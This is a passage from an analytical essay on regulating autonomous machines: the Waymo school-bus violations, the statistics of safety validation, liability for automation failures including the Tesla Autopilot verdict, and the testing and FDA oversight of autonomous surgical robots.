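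Designers have to choose what the machine does when no rule applies. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows any action its rules don't forbid, whereas Arkin's governor allows only actions that a rule requires. A car that used the governor's approach would stop whenever it met a situation its rules didn't cover. But the approach suits irreversible actions. A surgical robot tested on rabbits worked similarly, and could fire its electrosurgical tool only when five conditions held.

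### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly, even though it is about as precise as a traffic rule can be.

The case became a federal matter because of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

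Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

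In effect, the software ranked a courtesy to the bus above the law that protects the children getting off it. The courtesy rule predated the August release, but according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. Someone checking each rule separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

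The Austin school district had meanwhile counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. The district's lawyers complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of them came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. Austin officials could not impose the limit either because, as The Texas Tribune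 (2026) noted, they are forbidden to regulate self-driving cars. The families most exposed to the risk therefore had no local authority that could change the rules.

In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operating limits as soon as the pattern was clear. He points out that school districts publish their stops and times and that Austin has a bus-tracking app. Waymo could have used only a map and a clock to keep its cars away from those streets at those times, even if the cars failed to recognise the buses. This would have reduced service less than the district's demand, which covered more than eight hours of each school day.

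He also doubts Waymo's explanation because in many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or even slow down. The dates give him some support. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and if any of them happened in May, an August software release can't have caused it.

His comparison with human drivers is weaker. He compares 24 violations by some 200 Waymo cars with about 7,000 by all the other drivers in Austin, and estimates rates of 12% and 1%. But a robotaxi may drive many times as far in a day as a private car and meet many more buses. He makes a better point when he notes that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in one semester did not get a second ticket. Drivers learn from a fine, but a fault in Waymo's software stays in every car until the company corrects it.

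NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

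The car was right to stop and, if it was unsure, right to ask the agent, by the reasoning about acting thresholds. But it gave the agent's answer too much weight. Passing a school bus that is loading could kill a child, while waiting behind a parked one takes a minute or two. Waymo could have programmed its cars to treat every stopped school bus as loading, as Koopman suggests, and required stronger evidence than a single "No" before they moved.

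The NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of came after Waymo said it had completed the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

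Both statements can be true. The cars drove with the defect for about two months before the correction, and much more time has passed since, so most incidents could have happened after the correction even if the weekly rate dropped. Austin counted five more incidents in the eight weeks after 20 November, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before, although school holidays account for part of the difference. To judge the correction, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus and how often they passed it illegally. In December 2025, it asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

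## Testing the permission, withdrawing it and assigning responsibility

A count of school-bus violations means little without the number of buses the cars met. Test results also mean little without the number of trials, because a robot that has never injured a patient may be safe or may have operated on only a few patients.

### What a clean record shows

If a machine fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Analysts usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 operations without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000. In *How to do it*, a paper on difficult thyroid operations, a surgeon uses the rule to estimate the risk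 of complications that have not yet happened in their own practice.

The rule is too rough for fewer than about 30 trials, but an exact calculation works for any number. A robot that succeeds in eight operations out of eight could still have a failure rate of 31%, because a robot with that failure rate would succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. If it succeeds in three out of four, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Trials of autonomous surgical robots have often been this small. They can show that a robot is able to do an operation, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would fail.

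*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that researchers can also use the exact formula with a different level of confidence. At 80% confidence, the limit for eight successes falls from 31% to 18%, but only because the researchers accept a greater chance of being wrong.

A clean record also depends on how hard someone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. A leaking bile duct may take days to cause symptoms, so a trial on cadavers would miss many such injuries.

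### Why test-driving is not enough

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

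Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can test for them sooner. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

Fleets have since grown, and Waymo had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. But it drove those miles in ordinary service, so they are evidence about a permission it already had. Waymo describes its crash record as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its software is ready.

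A death during the test complicates the calculation. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same calculation for a test with no failures, and a developer who has a failure may not simply extend the test. If the developer allows for one death from the start, the test must cover about 435 million miles. Suppose the developer instead plans for none, has one at 200 million miles and then extends the test to 435 million. Under that policy, a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension would increase its chances of passing.

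The miles must also include the relevant hazards. A car could cover 275 million miles of dry motorway without ever meeting a school bus.

### What can fill the gap

Meeting existing vehicle standards does not show that a driverless car drives safely. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that such a car could satisfy every US federal safety rule and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because those rules did not cover automated driving systems.

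Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous event thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can move a pedestrian half a metre, darken the street and see when the car no longer brakes in time. But 275 million simulated miles show only how the car performs in the simulator. If nobody included a pedestrian thrown from another car's hood, those miles provide no evidence of how the car would respond to one. A system can also perform much worse outside the simulator, as the guidewire robot's warning program did in plastic veins.

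In silent running, often called shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and records what it would do while a human does the work. This tests its perception on real scenes, including ones nobody would have thought to simulate. It cannot show what would have happened if the machine had acted on its choices. If the software would have cut 3 mm to the left of where the surgeon did, the next images it receives still show the surgeon's cut. Silent running also doesn't test how well the surgeon would supervise the robot if it were doing the cutting.

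A staged release starts with a few machines under narrow operating limits and expands if they do well. It provides the first evidence of how the machine and its supervisors work together, but it puts people nearby at some risk. The early stages are too small to reveal rare failures. If ten cars each drive 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, their injury rate could still be almost eight times that of human drivers. Some failures also appear only when many machines are in use, as Waymo found when a power cut produced more requests for help than its staff could answer.

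A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a claim, such as "the robot will cut the main bile duct in fewer than 1 in 100,000 operations", and divides it into smaller, testable claims. These might be that the robot mislabels the duct in at most 1 in 1,000 operations and that the surgeon misses at most 1 in 100 of those errors. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a mislabeling would support the first claim, and 300 planted errors, all caught by the surgeon, would support the second. Testing the overall claim directly would take 300,000 operations.

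This assumes that the surgeon catches real errors as often as planted ones. If automation bias leads her to accept half of the real ones, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000. A good safety case therefore lists each assumption with the observation that would refute it.

A safety case also cannot show that the people who wrote it thought of every hazard or wanted to find any. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. Regulators should have someone outside the company look for flaws in the safety case, and pay that person whether or not the machine goes into service.

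### Compared with whom?

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to calculate, but the average includes drunk drivers, so a car can be safer than average and still be more dangerous than the sober driver it replaces. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal US crashes. Removing those crashes would lower the benchmark from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and lengthen the test from 275 million to about 466 million miles. This adjustment is crude, since alcohol does not cause every crash in which a driver has been drinking.

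The fairest way to test whether a machine should be permitted to act alone is usually to compare it with the best arrangement people would otherwise use. In surgery, this may be a surgeon and a robot working together. In the earlier example of a robot that confuses two ducts less often than the surgeon does, both were wrong at the same time in only 2 of 1,000 operations, so a pair that stopped to look again whenever they disagreed might do better than either alone. The hospital would have to measure the pair's performance to find out.

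The evidence must also come from the conditions that the permission covers. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence for permitting them to drive on unmapped country roads.

### Watching the machine in service

No test before release can settle the matter, so the permission should require the operator to keep collecting evidence. Injuries and deaths matter most, but near misses, broken rules and departures from the operating limits happen more often and give an earlier warning. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, a review of operating-room recorders, describes a Canadian study of 131 keyhole operations. Recordings let the researchers assess near misses with a needle that surgeons insert blind, even though those near misses caused no further harm.

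The record should also include uneventful use. *Recommendations for Intraoperative Adverse Events Data Collection in Clinical Studies* tells surgeons to report operations in which nothing went wrong, because nobody can calculate a rate without them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that calculating crash rates for self-driving vehicles requires mileage figures that only some operators publish.

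If incident counts aren't adjusted for miles driven, a growing fleet can seem to be getting more dangerous even when it isn't. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 US incidents of injury or property damage involving automated cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. It estimates that such cars had driven 300 million miles in total by the end of 2025, about 187 million of them that year. That leaves at most 113 million for 2024, so the rate was at least 4.8 incidents per million miles in 2024 and about 5.5 in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled, but on these estimates the rate rose by at most 15% and may have fallen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also suggests that wider deployment explains the rising counts, although its trends are not statistically significant.

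The choice of which events to count can hide a problem altogether. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that such incidents rarely appear in the crash reports federal regulators require. Definitions also change. NHTSA amended its reporting order in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so analysts have to check that counts from before and after the amendment are comparable.

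A machine can log overrides automatically, but a low count can mean that its supervisor is missing mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 operations. An attentive surgeon catches 18 and steps in needlessly 10 times, for a total of 28 overrides. A bored surgeon catches 5 and never steps in needlessly, so she has only 5 overrides, but she misses 15 mistakes instead of 2. A company can also lower the count by telling its staff to intervene less. The log becomes useful when engineers work out what would have happened without each override, as Kalra and Paddock say developers already do with test drives.

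### When to narrow the permission

Whoever grants the permission should write down in advance what would reduce it. One event is enough if it disproves an assumption the permission depends on. The Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian showed that its response to a collision was unsafe, whatever its crash rate. A robot that cuts a bile duct because it mislabelled the duct with high confidence should likewise lose its permission to cut until someone has explained the mistake.

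Other problems show up only in the rate of complications across many patients. The protocol for ISCAPE, a colon cancer surgery trial, offers a model for detecting them. Researchers review the results after every 25 patients and consider stopping if complications exceed the centre's usual rate by more than 30% (*Protocol for a phase II interventional trial investigating indocyanine green*). With so few patients, this threshold would often be misleading. If complications normally affect 20% of patients, researchers would expect five cases at the first review and consider stopping at seven. A procedure with the usual complication rate would reach seven by chance 22% of the time, while one that raised the rate by 30% would reach it slightly less than half the time. The protocol sensibly has researchers reconsider the trial at that point rather than end it automatically. For a surgical robot,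 the same approach could mean that a surgeon approves each cut until more data arrive.

Narrowing the permission is often better than withdrawing it, because outside the problem area the machine may be safer than whatever would replace it. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them on city streets. The company should have to supply new evidence to regain the permission it lost, since a promise that the fault was fixed was not enough in the school bus case.

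### What an update does to old evidence

A software update can make a long driving record much less informative. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) assembled 648 Waymo crashes from less than a year and an estimated 116 million miles of driving. The crashes were spread over four cities and three software versions, an average of 54 for each combination of city and version. If each version drove a third of the miles without a death, its true death rate could still be about seven times the human average.

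An update that changes what the machine recognises, predicts or chooses should reopen the permission. Starting again from zero after every update would be excessive, because most of the code usually stays the same. Engineers can replay old failures and recorded trips, run the new version without letting it control the machine, and then release it to a few machines before the rest. They should test the whole system, because a change to one part can alter behaviour elsewhere, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

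In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues want hospitals to suspend new robotic operations until they have installed every security patch, and to block changes during surgery. That is reasonable when a patch fixes a vulnerability an attacker could exploit. If the same patch also alters how the robot recognises tissue, the hospital should install it but have the robot ask for approval more often until the robot has been retested.

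### Who answers for harm

O'Sullivan and colleagues divide responsibility into accountability, liability and culpability. Roughly, these mean explaining what happened, compensating the victim and deserving blame or punishment. A machine can keep the records that an explanation needs, but it cannot pay damages from its own pocket or understand a punishment. The law therefore looks for people and organisations:

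| | Surgery | Road traffic | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person closest to the machine | The surgeon, for careless use or supervision | The user, while the law treats her as the driver | The operator, for knowingly taking part in an unlawful attack |
| Those who put it to use | The hospital, for its staff, training and maintenance | The fleet operator, for its cars and remote staff | The commander, for unlawful orders and for crimes she should have prevented; the state, for violations by its forces |
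| Maker | Defects and inadequate warnings | Defects and inadequate warnings | Often protected from lawsuits |

The surgeon has the clearest duty to an injured patient, because the patient is under her care. But she did not train the robot, and O'Sullivan and colleagues expect human operators to argue in court that the developer supplied inadequate software. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's supreme court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon.

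In self-driving vehicles, responsibility moves from the user to a company as the user has less to do. Britain has written this into law by giving users immunity for how an authorised car drives itself.

Victims have the least legal recourse in war. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars such claims over combat, and no court decided whether the ship's displays were defective. The families' compensation came instead from a 1996 settlement between the United States and Iran, in which the United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

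### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the machine and its maker. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' errors more than the systems that had confused them.

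In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said that a driver may be unable to keep paying attention on a dull road but is still responsible if the car crashes. He added that it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong". An operator who expects to be blamed for any mistaken override has a reason to let the machine carry on.

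The case of Uber's operator in Tempe fits the idea fairly well. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. She deserved part of the blame because she had looked away from the road, but the company deserved part of it too.

### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

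US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side accepted before the trial. Several facts count against McGee:

- He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road.
- He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.
- He said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he knew it was his job to react to a stop sign.

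Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but did not brake or sound a warning. The manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let the driver use it on a county road. In three months of ownership, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

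In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, the driver, had settled with the victims separately. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

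Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

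The Chamber, a business federation, also filed a brief supporting Tesla. It argues that McGee "overrode every safety feature" and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The first claim goes too far, because the car was still steering and the parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled its brakes. The Chamber also says that the features the victims' lawyers wanted, including a camera to watch the driver and a map-based limit on where Autopilot works, were not standard in the industry. They were uncommon, but Cadillac had sold a system with both since 2017.

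The Chamber makes a stronger point when it says that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms. However, a chime would have been far less disruptive than a needless stop, and the car did not sound one. The case against Tesla is weakest on causation, because the victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

McGee was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense, because he had a great deal of control and gave it up. Blaming him alone would still have protected Tesla in the way she describes. Only the company could see a pattern of inattention across its cars and change the software in response. A jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The Florida jury divided the blame between McGee and Tesla, and so did not treat the driver's fault as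 an excuse for the design.

Elish's idea more closely fits the remote agent who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. If the car had hit a child, the agent's "No" would have been an obvious cause, even though Waymo had chosen to let one answer decide whether the signals were active.

### Is anyone responsible at all?

Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), raised the opposite worry, that there may be nobody we can fairly blame. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, its programmers did not choose that attack, its commander could not foresee it and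 punishing the machine is pointless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to answer for each death.

The main reply is that people can be held responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable machine. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing how it responds to ambulances has risked other people's lives, even if she could not predict which ambulance it would hit. The same applies to a hospital that lets a robot cut after only eight successful trials. The law can also assign liability without fault, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries even if it was careful.

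This reply deals with liability and with reckless or careless use. It works less well when everyone took proper care and the machine still killed someone. Nobody may then deserve punishment, but the same is true of some accidents with ordinary machines, and the victim's family can still receive an explanation and compensation. Sparrow would answer that a deliberate attack differs from an accident because someone ought to have decided on it. His objection is therefore strongest for weapons that choose human targets and much weaker for a surgical robot that slips while holding a gallbladder.

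A company may also benefit from a gap in responsibility, where nobody understands its software well enough to be at fault. Regulators can discourage this by requiring a named person to sign the safety case, an insurer or the state to guarantee compensation, and the operator to preserve data that outsiders can read. The Florida case illustrates the need for the data requirement. The judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that, according to Electrek, the company had told the victims' side did not exist.

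## Surgical robots: the discretion granted so far

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Few of them make decisions about the patient. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 42 move only under a surgeon's continuous control, four carry out a preprogrammed task, and the other three also draw up a plan for the individual patient.

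### What robots do alone on patients

The table shows those three planning robots, one robot that follows a preprogrammed task, and a camera arm from *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a talk by an FDA official (Agler, 2026).

| Robot | What it does by itself | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| TSolution One | Mills bone for a hip or knee implant | A plan its software designs and the surgeon reviews |
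| iSR'obot Mona Lisa | Positions a needle guide and a depth stop for a prostate biopsy | A plan it proposes and the doctor can change |
| ARTAS iX | Lines up with hair follicles and harvests them | A plan, plus continuous tracking of each follicle |
| AquaBeam | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet | A treatment map based on ultrasound and a camera view |
| Maestro | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery | Recognition of the surgeon's instruments |

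The milling, biopsy and water-jet robots act on a map of the body that a doctor has already checked. The camera arm interprets live images, but it looks for instruments rather than organs, and a surgeon can correct a poor view without harming the patient. Only the hair robot clearly reads living tissue and acts on what it finds, and when it makes a mistake, the patient loses follicles. Its manufacturer advertises artificial intelligence, although Lee and colleagues found no mention of it in the robot's FDA summary.

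Gumbs and colleagues argue that surgery accepted autonomous devices long ago, citing the lasers that reshape the cornea and the machines that aim radiation at brain tumours, but note that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". A corneal laser has as little discretion as a bone-milling robot, so decades of good results with it are little evidence of how well a robot would perform when it has to find a bile duct.

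The level numbers don't show this difference and have already misled people. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes the 6% of FDA-cleared robots at Level 3 as able to suture or handle tissue autonomously. The robots in that group are the milling, biopsy and hair robots, none of which sutures.

### Eight gallbladders from pigs

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, had much more discretion than any of these products, because it had to find the duct and the artery before clipping and cutting them. Its software has two layers, as Kim, Chen and colleagues explain in *SRT-H* (2025). The upper layer analyzes the scene and issues an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction when something has gone wrong. The lower layer turns that instruction into movements. The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before,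 without human intervention.

The robot trained on about 17 hours of video, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same phase of the operation, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladder removals. It deliberately includes recoveries from mistakes, which a robot can't learn from recordings of perfect operations.

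Electronics360 reported that the robot was slower than a surgeon but achieved comparable results. The robot performed only part of the operation. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Science Friday that gallbladder surgery has about three large portions and that his team concentrated on clipping and cutting. Another portion is separating the gallbladder from the liver. In a patient, a surgeon must also clear away fat and scar tissue to see which duct is which.

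The organs were dead and outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes would be too few to rule out a high failure rate even if the operations had been on living patients, and these conditions were easier.

### Four rabbits

Robots were next tested on living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 trial in which researchers trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix. They clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes, on four live rabbits. The robot then operated on four others.

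In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The robot was to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring up the second instrument and cut with an electric current. It completed these steps in three of the four rabbits, after 34, 17 and 15 seconds of control. In the fourth, one arm began in an awkward position, and a guard on the joints stopped it before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

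Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth result to the controller rather than the learned software. A hospital would still have to count it as a failure of the robot, though a harmless one, because the arm stopped before it touched anything.

The robot could not identify the phase of the operation, so the surgeon pressed a key to announce each one. A separate program was supposed to recognise the phase from the camera image, but with the endoscope used in the trial its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the four phases would. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, the program had jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 10 seconds, and it could not correct the error because its designers had allowed it only to move forward through the phases.

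This was a serious gap in the robot's discretion, because the phase determines when cutting is appropriate. In simulation, the robot closed its jaws on the right tissue without a safety violation in 13 of 16 runs when it was given the phase, and in 4 of 16 when it relied on a program trained on surgical video to identify it.

Five conditions had to hold before the current could flow:

- The software's signal to fire exceeded a threshold.
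- It made the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The system was armed.
- An operator's interlock allowed it.

In the three completed operations, the jaws were closed at every recorded moment of firing. But none of the five conditions covers what the jaws are holding. If the software had misidentified a loop of bowel as the appendix, only the surgeon could have caught the error, and the current flowed for just 3 to 4.6 seconds in each animal.

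The team set a stricter limit on false firings than on missed ones, because a false firing burns tissue while a missed one delays the cut. On recordings kept out of training, it required a false-firing rate of at most 5% and a missed-firing rate of at most 30%. The software achieved 1.9% and 3.2%, respectively.

In the paper's other tests, the researchers varied how much of the image-reading network they retrained. With more retraining, the software predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more closely, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained too far against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A regulator that judged such robots by their accuracy on recorded operations could therefore approve the most dangerous version.

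### Later work, and work on people

Other robots had acted on their own inside living animals before the rabbit robot. Yee and colleagues cite the STAR robot, which joined pieces of intestine with the help of markers, and a 2025 project in which a robot trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips. They believe theirs was the first learned system to use electrosurgery in a live animal.

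More recently, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EndoRSI*, let an AI coding agent study an endoscope robot's failed attempts and rewrite the robot's software. Successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 with the first generation of the software to 17 of 21 with the fourth. The team then froze the final version and tested it on six pig specimens outside the body.

Autonomous camera control has advanced further than autonomous cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that tracks the phase of the operation, the instruments and the tissue. It controlled the camera throughout entire soft-tissue operations in living bodies, gave a better view than a human assistant and was associated with a lower reported workload. The software exercises real discretion based on its reading of the tissue, in a task where mistakes seldom injure anyone directly.

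The thoracic surgery review reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. It presumably means machine-learning systems that perform surgery, because the hair robot already works on patients. A US health research agency has offered up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes through the blood vessels, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). Such robots face the same problem as the brain-vein experiment, in which warnings left a surgeon about three seconds to respond.

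### What the FDA has settled

US law sorts medical devices into three risk classes. The FDA has put all the surgical robots it has cleared in Class II, for moderate risk. Most manufacturers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device with no equivalent can take the De Novo route, and a Class III device needs premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3.

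Equivalence to an earlier device is a poor test for discretion. A manufacturer could add a little autonomy with each new model, compare each one with the last, and eventually sell a robot that chooses where to cut, even though no one has judged the overall change. Lee and colleagues call this problem "predicate creep". Agler told developers that adding autonomy may change a device's class, so a Class II device might need premarket approval. A robot that identifies the duct it cuts should need that approval.

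In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots. Its subjects include the delay between command and movement, control of the instruments, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). According to Medmarc, the guidance applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision and excludes autonomous ones, though it suggests that some of its advice may be relevant to them.

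That boundary is hard to apply. The rabbit robot seems to fall on both sides because it moved and cut by itself while a surgeon supervised it. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to address questions about animal testing and simulation, which would matter even more for autonomous robots. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

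The FDA discussed the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop as a way to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients, and the programme included basic matters such as terminology. The United States therefore has no specific policy yet on how much a surgical robot may decide.

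Agler's August talk shows what worries the agency. Her first risk is that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. She also lists automation bias and its opposite, the rejection of good advice by surgeons, along with loss of awareness of the patient's condition and failure to adapt to unusual anatomy. Her remedies include animal and clinical studies and tests with real users, but not a minimum time for a person to step in, which her first risk seems to call for.

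### A scale for generative AI

Another FDA document, from 18 August 2026, comes closer to a general theory of discretion. It proposes rating software on two axes, which Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first is whether the software informs, directs someone's action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. This corrects the main fault of the autonomy levels, since a camera arm and a cutting robot could have the same rating on the first axis but very different ratings on the second.

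The scale still treats supervision as a single level, whether the surgeon has half a minute to react or half a second. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each combination requires or how the combinations match the three device classes.

The proposal also covers only generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. A milling robot is clearly outside it. The rabbit robot is harder to classify because it generates its movements with diffusion, a technique also used to generate pictures. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion and changes no policy.

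The FDA is considering tests modelled on a doctor's education, with examinations, then supervised practice and regular reassessment. This approach would suit surgery well. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring later. That may be reasonable for software that drafts a report, but with a robot that cuts, patients treated during the monitoring period would bear the risk from that uncertainty.

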